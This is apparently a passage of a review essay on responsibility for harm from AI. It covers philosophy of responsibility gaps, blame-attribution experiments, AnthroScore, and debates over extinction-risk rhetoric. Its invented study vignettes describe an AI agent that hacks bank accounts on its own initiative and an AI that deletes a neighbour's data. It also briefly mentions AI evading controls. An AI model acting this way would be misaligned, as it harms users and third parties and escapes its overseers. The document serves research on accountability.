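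Nyholm accepted that responsibility gaps could appear if people lost control of advanced robots and could not turn them off. His account of supervision therefore does not cover the situation that most worries people who work on the control problem. But he also remarked that there would be a clear gap if a robot materialised on a battlefield out of nowhere. AI systems do not arise that way. Even if nobody can stop a system now, people trained and released it when they could have decided not to.

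In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, which OpenAI funded, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) apply this reasoning to the companies that build AI agents. Castro also co-wrote the article on agency laundering. They take four levels of responsibility from the philosopher David Shoemaker. A man who has a seizure and crashes into a bank is only causally responsible for the damage. If a child helps rob the bank because he thinks it is a game, the act is attributable to him, since he intends what he does. If he knows that the robbery is about money, he is also answerable, because he can give the reason for it. Only someone who also understands why robbery is wrong is accountable.

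Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that current AI agents get beyond the first level, so accountability has to come from people. They argue that developers owe a duty of care to their agents' users and to society, which means taking precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm. Harm would count as foreseeable if that kind of harm was likely from an agent with those powers, even if the company could not have predicted exactly what its agent did.

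They also observe that a developer can change how much responsibility falls on users by deciding how much supervision to expect of them. This is worrying in light of Elish's moral crumple zones, because a company could tell customers to check everything its agent does, knowing that hardly anyone will, and then blame them for not checking.

A duty at the moment of release doesn't fully close the responsibility gap. If two companies release equally reckless systems and only one system kills someone, both companies have broken the same duty, and it is not obvious why one should take more blame. People will still want to blame the company whose system killed someone. Champagne and Tonkens (2015) suggest in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that the holder of a prestigious office could agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever a machine does, even without any other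 connection to its acts. If a chief executive had to sign such an agreement before each release, punishing her would be less unfair because she would have accepted the risk, and she might read the safety report more carefully before signing.

### More agency without less responsibility

Chan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Cambridge, wrote for a conference on fairness and accountability, where many people shared the critics' concerns. They chose the word "agency" deliberately, to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do. They named Johnson and Verdicchio's article as an example of that view. They treat agency as a matter of degree, which rises with four features:

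1. Underspecification: how far the system can reach a goal without anyone telling it how.
2. Directness of impact: how far it affects the world without a person stepping in.
3. Goal-directedness: how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a measurable objective.
4. Long-term planning: how far its decisions depend on one another over a long period.

A search engine has little agency in this sense. Someone who uses one for a literature review still has to choose the queries, read the papers and write the review. A system that produced the whole review from the name of the subject would have more agency. A factory robot can run for days without an operator and still have no agency on this account, because it only makes its assigned product inside the factory.

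None of the features requires consciousness, and developers strongly influence all of them. They decide whether a person must approve each action and how long a task the system may take on. Calling a system "highly agentic" therefore partly describes its developer's choices. The term is more compatible with the critics' emphasis on human choices than their suspicion of it suggests.

Chan and colleagues agree with the critics that anthropomorphism mystifies the technology and hides the often exploited workers behind it, and they too want to hold companies and regulators accountable. But they think that critics who dismiss AI agency as a myth make these problems worse. They argue that someone who believes machines cannot have agency will never notice that she is handing her own over to them. They also want to look beyond individual blame. A developer may be at fault for a harmful system, but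 economic incentives and company culture may have pushed her to release it.

### What control-problem writers ask of companies

Yudkowsky is among the people who talk most about uncontrolled AI, and he asks a lot of companies, which would be surprising if such talk were mainly a way of excusing them. In 2008 he described the danger as a series of mistakes by developers. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he published with Nate Soares in 2025, calls for an international treaty to stop anyone, meaning any developer, from building superintelligent AI. A company could live with a great deal of bad publicity more easily than with that treaty.

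Prevention is only part of accountability, though. A ban on superintelligence would not give the girls in the Grok images an explanation or compensation. A writer can demand a lot of companies' future conduct and still say little about what those companies owe people now.

A better example for the critics is the one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published in 2023. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. It does not mention who creates the risk or who should reduce it. The comparison with pandemics obscures responsibility further, because AI is a product that companies sell and a pandemic is not. Heads of leading AI companies signed the statement, which did not commit them to any action.

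### Attempts to deal with present and future harm together

Several writers accept the worry about control but want to change how people study it. Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made this case in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023). They noted that big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They argued that the technical agenda for AI safety could not answer the critical questions, and that only a "sociotechnical approach" could limit both present and future dangers. Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that such an approach considers a technical system's risks in the context of the social systems around it.

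A technical researcher might ask whether a model will reliably obey its operator, while a sociotechnical researcher would also ask who the operator is and what the model will do to everyone else if it obeys. Bostrom's two principal–agent problems left out these other people. In November 2023, Lazar helped organise Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024), which brought AI safety researchers together with researchers on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics.

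Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, recommended ordinary risk management. Companies often plot risks on a grid by likelihood and potential damage. Sætra and Danaher tentatively rated extinction from runaway AI as unlikely but catastrophic, and discrimination by AI systems as almost certain but less damaging overall. A well-run chemical company that faces toxic spills this year and the end of its business model in thirty years plans for both, in proportion. Sætra and Danaher thought governments could do the same with AI.

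Sætra and Danaher also wanted people to evaluate a risk separately from the politics of discussing it. Someone could be right that a chief executive warns of extinction to avoid regulation and still know nothing more about how likely extinction is. They doubted that this would satisfy everyone, and mentioned Bender, Gebru and Torres as critics who would probably see little point in filling in a grid with people whose motives they distrust.

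A grid of likelihood and damage also doesn't show who creates each risk, so "discrimination" and "runaway AI" appear on it as if nobody caused them. Sætra and Danaher do warn that companies may try to transfer a risk to somebody else. Companies often keep a list that assigns each risk to a named manager, and a public version naming developers and deployers would partly answer the critics' objection.

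Others reject the division between the two kinds of work. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) recommends judging every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits, whether it concerns bias or the alignment of advanced systems. An article in the legal publication Lawfare calls concern about short-term and long-term risks "mostly complementary", since both strengthen the case for regulating AI at every stage from design to deployment. This argument is most convincing for measures that address both kinds of risk, such as inspecting a model before its release for racial bias and for signs that it evades its controls. It is less convincing for research funding, because a grant for one kind of research cannot also pay for another.

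### Compatible questions can still compete

Critics can accept that the two questions are logically compatible and still object that people who get an answer to one may lose interest in the other. Newspapers have limited space on the front page, and parliamentary committees have limited time for hearings. Sætra and Danaher concede that a focus on extinction would be a problem if the attention of scientists, the public and regulators is scarce, though they think it might turn out not to be. The company also has the logs and the engineers, so it can explain within days, in its own words, what its system did, while a regulator may need months to find out who approved the release.

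In law, agency and accountability are not fully separate questions. The claim that a model did something nobody could have foreseen is about the model's agency, but it is also a defence wherever liability depends on foresight. A company that has spent months telling the public that its systems have minds of their own may find it easier to persuade a jury of that claim.

The effect on blame is harder to guess. Nyholm reports an argument by Danaher that when a machine hurts someone, people want to punish somebody, but there may be nobody who deserves it. A vivid account of the machine's goals might absorb some of that anger and spare the company blame. Or, since punishing software isn't very satisfying, it might lead people to look for a human to punish.

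Aviation keeps the two questions from competing by giving them to different institutions. Under international rules, accident investigators find out why an aircraft crashed in order to prevent another crash. They don't apportion blame, which courts do separately. This works because both institutions have staff, powers and time. If only those studying the technical causes have these resources, the question of blame may go unanswered, even though someone could in principle ask it.

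Whether describing an AI system as an agent makes people less likely to ask who is accountable is an empirical question. Chan and colleagues write that attributing agency to a system "in no way shifts moral responsibility from humans onto that system", which is a claim about where responsibility ought to lie. They also cite a survey by Sullivan and Fosso Wamba on where people actually place it. Respondents tended to hold the developers of fictional AI robots morally responsible, but people who have just read that a real system hurt someone may judge differently.

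## Experiments on who gets blamed when an AI causes harm

Suppose a nurse gives a patient the wrong dose because the hospital's software filled in the wrong number. Her colleagues will probably blame her less than if she had typed the number herself, because the software contributed to the mistake. But if they blamed her less only because the incident report read "the software gave the wrong dose" instead of "the nurse gave the wrong dose", they would be responding to the wording.

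Researchers have looked for both effects in experiments on AI. Autonomy experiments change what the system does in a story, such as whether it follows an order or makes its own plan. Wording experiments keep the events the same and change only how the story describes them. The blame claim is about descriptions, so only wording experiments test it directly. Autonomy experiments are still relevant because, if people blame an AI system more when it chooses a crime by itself, a report that exaggerates its independence could mislead them about whom to blame.

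### Who chose the crime

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five experiments with British and American participants, all about the same bank hack. In the first, 50 people read about Henry Brown, who asked a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". He didn't suggest anything illegal, but the system decided to hack into hundreds of bank accounts, and the bank and its customers lost millions of dollars. Participants rated how much Brown and the AI system each caused the loss, deserved blame for it and could have foreseen it. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the AI system higher than Brown on average for both blame (78.4 to 45) and causing the loss (80.4 to 42.2).

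Participants rated Brown and the AI system separately, so they could have given both full blame. But the story didn't mention the company that built the system, and participants weren't asked to rate the company's blame. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people who blame an AI system blame its developer less.

In the second experiment, Brown wanted money for a political campaign, and each participant read one of three versions of the story:

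- Low agency: Brown told the AI system to make money by breaking into accounts at the bank, and it did.
- Medium agency: Brown asked only for quick money, and the AI system chose to hack the bank.
- High agency: Brown only told the AI system about his political plans and his wish to fund them. The system concluded that money would increase its own influence, and hacked the bank to get some.

In the low-agency version, a case of misuse, Brown ordered the crime, and participants gave him 87 for blame and the AI system 47. The other two versions are cases of misalignment. When the AI system chose the crime after a vague request, participants gave Brown 50 and the AI system 74. When the system also had its own goal, the ratings were almost the same, at 49 and 73.

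The causal ratings followed the same pattern. The AI system's rating was 62 in the low-agency version, about 80 in the medium one and 78 in the high one. The difference between medium and high was not statistically significant. Only about fifty people read each version, so the study could have missed a real difference of ten points, but there was no sign of one in the ratings.

So people seem to care much more about who chose the illegal means than about who chose the goal. The Grok images resemble the low-agency story, but a headline that mentions only Grok might make readers imagine something closer to the medium-agency one. They would then blame the users less than if they knew the users had requested the images.

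The stories also differed in their wording. In the medium-agency version, the AI system "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously", while the low-agency version called Brown "a malicious user". Experiments on autonomy usually change some of the wording along with the facts, because it is hard to describe a system making a choice without a verb like "decide". We therefore can't easily tell how much of the 27-point rise in the AI system's blame came from the wording and how much from the facts.

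For the third experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI system gave the instructions and Brown did the hacking. The results show that people hold humans to a higher standard:

| What the hacker did | Blame if the hacker was Brown | Blame if the hacker was the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed an order to hack the bank | 87 | 47 |
| Chose to hack the bank after a vague request for money | 94 | 74 |

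Participants gave an AI system that obeyed an order to commit a crime a little over half the blame they gave a person who did the same. They may have assumed that only the person could have refused.

One of the role-swapped stories happens to use "rogue", the word critics dislike most. Participants gave "the rogue AI system" a blame rating of 57 when it ordered Brown to hack the bank. They gave the AI system 26 in the version where it only asked him for money and was not called "rogue". Ordering a crime is worse than asking for money, so the word may not have contributed to the difference.

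### Adding a negligent developer

Carro and Lagnado included the developer in their fourth experiment. In the low-agency version, the developer had learned from security tests that the system could suggest ways to attack banks, but released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. In the medium-agency version, the developer had done too little security testing, and experts said more testing could have revealed the problem. Brown also left the system unsupervised while he went grocery shopping.

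The table gives the average blame ratings, with those from the second experiment for comparison.

| Story | User | AI system | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low agency, no developer mentioned | 87 | 47 | not rated |
| Low agency, developer ignored its test results | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| Medium agency, no developer mentioned | 50 | 74 | not rated |
| Medium agency, developer did too little testing | 36 | 68 | 82 |

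When Brown had ordered the crime, mentioning the developer made no difference to how much people blamed him. When he had only asked for money, his blame fell from 50 to 36. The AI system's blame did not change significantly, falling from 74 to 68. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human to the story affects how people judge the other humans in it, but not how they judge the AI system.

That conclusion is a little too strong. Both ratings fell, and Brown's did not fall significantly more than the AI system's. The two experiments also used different participants, and their stories differed in other ways. The new story left out Brown's political campaign, which may have been part of the reason some participants blamed him in the earlier experiment. The shopping trip is a less likely explanation, since leaving the system unsupervised should have made him look worse.

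The developer's ratings hardly changed between the two versions, at 78 and 82 for blame and also 78 and 82 for how far it had caused the loss. But the developer also behaved differently in the two versions, so these ratings don't show that people blame developers equally however independent the AI system is. Knowingly releasing a dangerous product is arguably worse than failing to test it, so all else equal, people might have blamed the developer more in the low-agency version. Perhaps the AI system's greater independence, or the lack of a criminal user, added about as much blame in the medium-agency version. To find out, an experimenter would have to keep the developer's conduct the same in both.

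Even so, 82 out of 100 is a lot of blame for the developer of a system that chose its own crime, and significantly more than participants gave the system itself. Carro and Lagnado take this as evidence against the responsibility gap. It is evidence that people readily blame developers in such cases, but Matthias and Sparrow were asking whether that blame would be fair, and people's willingness to blame someone can't settle that question.

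Participants blamed the AI system heavily and the developer even more, which is harder to reconcile with the blame claim. A critic can reply that the story said what the developer had done wrong. The reports that critics complain about leave this out, and neither the first nor the second experiment asked participants what they thought of a developer nobody had mentioned.

The fifth experiment again left out the developer and described the AI system as two parts, a language model that worked out the steps and a tool that carried them out. This barely affected the ratings when Brown had ordered the hack. When he had only asked for money, his blame fell to 28, compared with 50 when the story treated the AI system as a single thing. Adding a negligent developer to the story had reduced his blame by less. Participants gave the language model 70 and the tool 79.

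This is close to a wording experiment, because the hack was the same and many AI agents consist of a model and tools anyway. It suggests that describing the machinery in more detail can make a person seem less important, even when readers don't have to divide a fixed amount of blame. The usual cautions about comparing separate groups of participants apply. If companies benefit in the same way, an incident report that describes a model, a test environment and a monitoring system might shield a company better than one that says "the AI did it".

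### Where the AI system's share of the fault goes

Jurors in American civil cases often have to divide fault into shares that add up to 100%. They can't assign any to an AI system, because it is not a legal person. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied where people put the fault they would have assigned to the system if they could. They recruited 199 Americans with university degrees as mock jurors, taught them a simplified legal test for fault, and gave each two of four invented lawsuits over a loss of $100,000.

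In one lawsuit, a restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix his slow website and gives it the password to a server he shares with a neighbour. The system deletes the neighbour's data to free up space. In another, an author emails his unpublished novel to an editor, who uploads it to an AI system for feedback. The company that runs the system trains it on users' files unless they opt out, and strangers later get the system to reproduce long passages of the novel.

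The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI system, the user and the system itself. Nguyen and colleagues then told them that the system could not bear any fault, and had them divide the fault again among the other three.

In the first round, 36% of jurors assigned the AI system some fault in at least one of their two cases. Jurors did so in 97 of the 389 individual verdicts, or a quarter. They blamed the AI system more often when its company also bore some responsibility. They assigned it fault in about 40% of verdicts on the leaked novel and 37% of those on the deleted data, compared with 16% and 10% in the two lawsuits where the company had done nothing to cause the harm.

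One juror reasoned as critics fear, giving the AI system 65% of the fault for deleting the data and assigning no separate blame to the company because it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another gave the system 35% of the fault but thought it could delete files only if "the parameters from the deployer allow it to".

Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for fault that moves from the AI system to the user or the victim when the system is removed from consideration. They measure it in two ways and illustrate both with three jurors in the case of the leaked novel. In the first round, each juror assigned 10% of the fault to the author, 40% to the company, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI system.

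The absolute measure assumes that the company should take over all of its system's fault. The company would then have 40 + 15 = 55% of the fault, while the author would stay at 10% and the editor at 35%. Any increase in the author's or editor's share counts as leakage.

The proportional measure assumes that the three remaining parties should keep their shares in the same ratio. Those shares add up to 85%, so dividing each by 0.85 brings the total to 100%. This gives the author 11.8%, the company 47.1% and the editor 41.2%. Only what the author and the editor receive beyond these figures counts as leakage.

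| Juror | Author | Company | Editor | Absolute leakage | Proportional leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 55% | 35% | 0 points | −7.9 points |
| B | 12% | 47% | 41% | 8 points | about 0 points |
| C | 25% | 30% | 45% | 25 points | 17.1 points |

Juror A gave the AI system's whole share to the company. The proportional figure is negative because the company received 7.9 points more than its proportional share. Juror B kept the three parties' shares in the same ratio, which counts as leakage only if the company should have received the AI system's whole share. Juror C increased the shares of the author and the editor so much that the result counts as leakage on both measures.

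Ignoring very small shifts, Nguyen and colleagues found absolute leakage in 71 (73%) of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI system. They found proportional leakage in 26 (27%) of 95 verdicts, after excluding two that had given the system all of the fault and so had no ratio to preserve. These are about 18% and 7% of all 389 verdicts.

The 73% figure depends on a view about who ought to pay, which many people hold but Juror B may not. The 27% figure is a better guide to how often jurors turned against the user or the victim. The verdicts against the user resembled Elish's moral crumple zone. Jurors who turned against the victim could also reduce his compensation. If a court simply deducted his share of the fault, Juror C's second verdict would reduce the amount from $90,000 to $75,000.

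It is harder to say what leakage means for the blame claim. Juror B raised the company's share from 40% to 47% when the AI system could no longer be blamed, so the option of blaming the system had lowered the company's share by 7 points. Juror C reduced the company's share from 40% to 30%, so the company did better when she could not blame the system. All the jurors received the same instruction between the two rounds, and no comparison group answered twice without it. Some jurors might have changed their minds on a second look anyway.

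Jurors are unlikely to correct for leakage by adjusting their fault percentages to reach the payout they want. In a third round, Nguyen and colleagues showed jurors what their percentages would mean in dollars. They also told some jurors of a legal rule under which a small change in fault could greatly change what a victim received. Only 10 of 258 verdicts in that group moved across the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the group not told of such a rule.

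### Does a machine get blamed because it seems to have a mind?

Critics often argue that talk of uncontrolled AI hides the people responsible through anthropomorphism, because readers who see a mind in an AI system will blame it instead of the company. The experimental evidence for this explanation is mixed.

Nguyen and colleagues asked their jurors how capable the AI systems they used in daily life were of planning, self-control, and feeling pain or pleasure. Jurors who gave higher ratings tended to assign slightly more fault to the AI systems in the lawsuits, but the correlations were only 0.12 for planning and self-control and 0.11 for pain and pleasure (1 would be a perfect match). Both results were compatible with no link. However, the questions were not about the systems in the lawsuits. Two-thirds of jurors also gave the lowest possible answer to both questions about feeling, so the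 answers may have varied too little to reveal much of a link.

Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found a clearer effect in the direction critics expect. According to Carro and Lagnado's summary, people who thought an AI system had more of a mind blamed it more and held the human involved less accountable.

Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, got a different result. They were interested in *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait that a Paris art collective made with a machine-learning program and sold at Christie's for $432,500. Participants read about a similar artwork and rated how responsible the AI system and several people were for it. Those who saw the system as more human-like held it more responsible, but they also assigned more responsibility to the technologist who created the learning algorithm and to the people whose work had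 gone into training the system. They held the artist about as responsible as other participants did.

Shank and DeSanti (2018) used stories based on real AI failures that had been in the news. According to Nguyen and colleagues, when a story described a moral violation, participants considered the AI system's conduct more wrong but did not think worse of the organisation, the programmers or the users behind it. This doesn't support the claim that blame shifts from people to the AI, because the organisation didn't receive less disapproval. Critics can still fairly worry that the organisation seems to escape the extra disapproval.

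Studies conflict on whether people blame a machine more or less than a human who does the same thing. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, told 513 Americans about Jarvis, who uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that could make its own decisions. Participants considered the act about equally wrong in all three cases, and whether Jarvis knew of the pollution affected their judgments much more. Carro and Lagnado cite the experiment as evidence that people blamed the robot less, while Nguyen and colleagues cite it as evidence that blame was roughly similar. Both could be right if the difference was small. But Stuart and Kneer asked only about Jarvis, so their results don't show how much participants blamed the farming company whose fields he managed.

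Research on cars shows the same disagreement. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Awad and colleagues found that people blamed the automated driver less when it shared control with a person and both made mistakes, whereas Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones. Using AI can also increase the blame a person receives. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* describes an experiment with 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. British participants blamed someone more for harmful content if they had used a language model to produce it than if they had not used AI.

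These studies measured blame for people in different roles, so some of their findings may not really conflict. In a story about a self-driving car, the human is the person behind the wheel, who might have prevented the crash, while in a story about AI art, the human may have written an algorithm years before. A machine that seems to have a mind could make its user seem less important and its designer more important. Whether people blame humans less would then depend on which human they are judging.

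### Changing only the words

Wording can probably affect blame. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) describes an earlier experiment about a Mrs Smith, who reaches for a napkin and sets fire to a tablecloth. People who read that she "toppled the candle" blamed her more, and thought she should pay more, than people who read that "the candle toppled".

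That experiment supports the advice to make the company the subject of the sentence. But it doesn't show that the company gets less blame when the AI system is the subject, because both versions were about a person and a candle, and nobody would blame the candle. Petersen and Almor therefore ran a similar experiment with an AI system.

The researchers wrote two versions of a story about "Dr. A.I.", a chatbot made by the company Health A.I. that gives dangerous advice for treating a cold. Several people end up in hospital and one dies. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "tried to provide" good advice based on "what it knew", and "made an error when it recommended" the dangerous cure. In the instrument version, the company created Dr. A.I. and designed it to give good advice using the company's data, and the recommendation "was generated by" it. Participants rated the responsibility of the company,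 the AI system and the patients from 1 to 100. The researchers analysed answers from 122 participants, all from psychology and linguistics classes at the University of South Carolina.

Petersen and Almor report that agent wording reduced how much responsibility participants assigned to the company, as the blame claim predicts. This result comes from a regression, a statistical model that here also accounted for participants' experience with AI. The plain averages don't show the reduction. Readers of the agent version gave the company an average responsibility rating of 72.1, and readers of the instrument version gave it 69.3, a small difference in the opposite direction. The two groups rated the AI system nearly the same, at 49.9 and 49.1.

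Petersen and Almor did not consider the averages very informative, because the ratings clustered at points such as 0, 50 and 100. Wording could also affect experienced and inexperienced readers in opposite ways that cancel out. But in the regression models, the effect of wording has a negative sign for both the AI system and the company. Petersen and Almor interpret this as *more* responsibility for the AI system under agent wording, but *less* for the company. Unless they coded the two models differently, one interpretation must be backwards, and the averages suggest that it is the one about the company.

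Even if the researchers' interpretation is right, the results don't look like blame moving from the company to the AI system. Describing the system as an agent led only people with little experience of AI to hold it more responsible, and mainly people with a lot of experience to hold the company less responsible. If blame had moved, the same people should have blamed the system more and the company less.

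The two stories also differ in more than grammar. Only the agent version included the statement that Dr. A.I. "made an error", and only the instrument version mentioned that the system used the company's data. Both versions named the company and ended with the patients' families preparing to sue it, which strongly hints at whom to hold responsible. A news story that never mentioned the company might have a larger effect.

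Epstein and colleagues ran an earlier wording experiment in the second part of their research on art. Some participants read about an AI system that a human artist used as a tool, and others read about an AI artist. Reading about an AI artist led participants to see the system as more human-like and to assign it more responsibility. They also assigned less responsibility to the human artist and more to the technologist. When they divided $400,000 in prize money or fines, they again gave less to the artist and more to the technologist. These effects appeared both when the artwork sold at a prestigious auction house and when it broke copyright law.

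This is the clearest evidence that agent wording can shift responsibility from one person to another. Whether it supports the blame claim depends on which of these people an AI company resembles. If the company is like the technologist, who created the learning algorithm, the result suggests that agent wording makes people hold it more responsible. But Epstein and colleagues describe the artist as the person who trains a system using an existing algorithm and other people's work. That also fairly describes a company training a language model, in which case agent wording would make people hold the company less responsible.

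The difference matters less when separate firms do the two jobs. Suppose a chatbot that a bank bought from an AI company gives a customer bad advice. The bank is more like the artist, who uses someone else's technology, and the AI company is more like the technologist. Agent wording might then reduce the bank's share of the blame and increase the AI company's, so the blame claim would be right about deployers but not developers.

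Art is also an unusual subject, since many people have strong views about whether a machine can be an artist, and breaking copyright law is a milder harm than a death. Calling the AI system an artist also suggests that it did the creative work, so readers may have been responding partly to what they took to be a fact.

A better experiment would describe a serious accident in four versions without changing the facts. Each version would present either the AI system or the company as the doer, and would either include or omit a paragraph about what the company knew before the release. If presenting the AI as the doer reduced blame for the company only when that paragraph was missing, a reporter could safely open with "the AI went rogue", as long as she went on to explain what the company had done.

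## Studies of news coverage, policy documents and public attention

Experiments on blame show how people respond to stories that researchers wrote. How much this matters outside the laboratory depends on what people actually read. Researchers have used computer programs to measure how common human-like descriptions of technology are in large numbers of research papers and headlines.

### Scoring sentences by their pronouns

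*AnthroScore* (Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024) measures whether a sentence describes a technology as if it were a person. It relies on the fact that English speakers usually call a person "he" or "she" and a thing "it". A program blanks out the mention of the technology, such as "the model" in "The model struggles with long questions", and a language model estimates how likely various words are to fill the blank. If "she" is more likely than "it", the sentence counts as describing the technology as a person.

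The sentence's score is the natural logarithm of a ratio:

score = ln (probability of a human pronoun ÷ probability of a non-human pronoun)

Suppose the language model gives "he", "she" and similar words a combined probability of 20%, and gives "it" and similar words 5%. The ratio is 4, so the score is about 1.4. If the probabilities were 1% and 60%, the score would be about −4.1. A score of zero means both kinds of pronoun are equally likely. The score for a longer text, or a year of texts, is the average over its sentences.

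To check the measure, two of the researchers read 400 sentences without seeing the scores and marked those they thought treated technology as human. The marked sentences were significantly more likely than the others to have above-average scores.

Cheng and colleagues then measured anthropomorphism in about 600,000 abstracts of papers in computer science and statistics and 55,000 in computational linguistics, all from 2007 to 2023. Scores rose in both collections, and papers about language models scored higher than other papers. Part of the rise came from the growth of machine learning as a field. Among the ten largest fields in the bigger collection, scores rose significantly only in machine learning.

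They also scored 13,719 news headlines, with their opening lines, that reported on some of these papers. The headlines scored higher than the abstracts, even when the comparison included only papers that had made the news. This suggests that journalists add some anthropomorphism. The headlines' scores did not rise significantly over time, but the program could use only about 3,000 sentences from them, so the analysis might have missed a small increase.

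Most sentences about technology still don't describe it as a person. In a random sample, the average score was −3.28, meaning "it" was about 27 times as likely as "he" or "she". But it is fairly common for an abstract to have at least one sentence that describes technology as a person. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) found that the share of abstracts with at least one sentence scoring above zero rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. Among papers that mention large language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%. Since one sentence is enough, the share could also rise because researchers mention their models more often, without describing them any differently.

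The sentences that score highly are not mainly about uncontrolled AI. One from the news reads, "The algorithms also picked up on racial biases linking Black people to weapons." Critics want reporters to cover present harms like this one. Another says that language models "don't actually think". The program's main list of search words includes "system", "model" and "algorithm" but not "AI" alone, so it would skip a sentence like "The AI went rogue".

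### Who is missing from the texts

AnthroScore gives some indication of whether people appear in a sentence. In the news, low-scoring sentences often contain verbs like "develop", "build" and "use", because somebody is doing these things to the technology. But the program scores each sentence separately, so it would give "The chatbot apologised" the same score whether the article went on to investigate the company or never mentioned it.

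A lower score also doesn't mean that the writer has named the people responsible. Cheng and colleagues advise researchers to replace "the model struggles" with a phrase such as "the model's performance is poor", which doesn't mention the developer either.

To test the critics' complaint directly, researchers would have to read a sample of reports about AI harms and record whether each one names the developer or deployer and describes what it did. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) did something similar for academic papers on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. They searched two large databases for papers on AI and existential risk, using search terms that included "rogue AI". They found 233 results and kept 81 after removing duplicates and off-topic papers. At least two of the three researchers read each paper and noted, among other things,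 which economic, political and material conditions it discussed.

Bareis and colleagues write that almost none of the papers discussed such conditions, and that the papers usually present AI as an "autonomous agent" whose abilities simply keep increasing. They single out one paper for explicitly addressing the interests and power of big technology companies.

This supports the impression that academic writing about uncontrolled AI tends to leave companies out. But plenty of technical writing does so without protecting anyone, such as an engineer's explanation of why bridges sway in the wind. Bareis and colleagues did not check whether papers on other topics, such as biased hiring software, mention companies more often. They also wrote as critics, who think that existential risks from AI are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible futures. They acknowledge that other critics seem to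 publish in places their databases don't cover.

Bareis and colleagues also mention SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required companies to test their models for safety and made them legally liable. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Bareis and colleagues object to the bill's language about catastrophic harm as alarmist, but the bill used that language in rules for the companies.

### AlgorithmWatch's case that attention moved

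The attention claim became prominent in 2023, after the heads of leading AI companies signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. That June, a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A reply, *Big bang, low bar*, notes that the subject had recently come up in the White House, in 10 Downing Street and in a speech to the European Parliament. In interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, experts also worried that stories about superintelligence might distract people from more pressing issues. The experts were giving their opinions, and nobody had measured whether this distraction was happening.

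AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making, has tried to support the claim with evidence from policy and funding. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, its head of journalism, Kayser-Bril (2026), compares AI companies with cigarette companies. In December 1953, tobacco executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril thinks AI executives respond to evidence of current harm by pointing to a much bigger future danger, which makes current harm look small and lets them argue that only they can control what they have built.

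Kayser-Bril's evidence is a change in what governments wrote and said. He reports that US government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. But in a speech in September 2023, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the companies' warning about extinction and moments later praised voluntary rules that the industry had designed. A few months after that, he says, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

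A handful of documents can't show how much attention governments gave to each risk. The White House's main report on AI in 2016 already mentioned that people might lose control of superintelligent machines, though it concluded that this possibility should have little effect on current policy. The technology also changed between 2021 and 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 a few months later, and a politician who tried them might have become more worried without any encouragement from the industry. Adding extinction to a list of risks also doesn't remove discrimination from it. It would be much better evidence if von der Leyen had opposed parts of the AI Act because she was worried about extinction, but the order of events doesn't establish that she did.

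In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) present AlgorithmWatch's argument that research funding is a sign that superintelligence has come to seem humanity's most urgent question. They write that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder with roots in effective altruism, "has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment", which means research on getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend.

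Their source for the figure is an overview of AI safety funding published in 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum. They don't say which years the figure covers. The same sentence describes what OpenAI has funded "since 2023", so a reader could easily take the $336 million for recent spending, but an overview from 2023 must mostly count earlier grants.

Loi and colleagues say that effective altruism and longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future, receive "outsized resources", but they don't compare the $336 million with any other figure, such as a total for work on present harms. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced that they would give more than $200 million to such work, without saying over how many years. The two figures don't show which kind of work gets more money, because one is a total of past grants by a single funder, the other is a pledge by ten, and neither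 includes spending by governments, universities and companies.

Loi and colleagues also give a reason, independent of the figure, to expect competition. Some longtermists multiply the probability of a disaster by the number of lives at stake, including future ones. Suppose that 10 trillion people could live in the future if humanity survives. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would then be worth 100 billion lives, many times the number of people alive today. No measure against discrimination could compete with that, so a funder who decided everything this way would never pay for one. The argument is convincing for such a funder, but much weaker for a senator or a newspaper editor, who probably doesn't make decisions this way.

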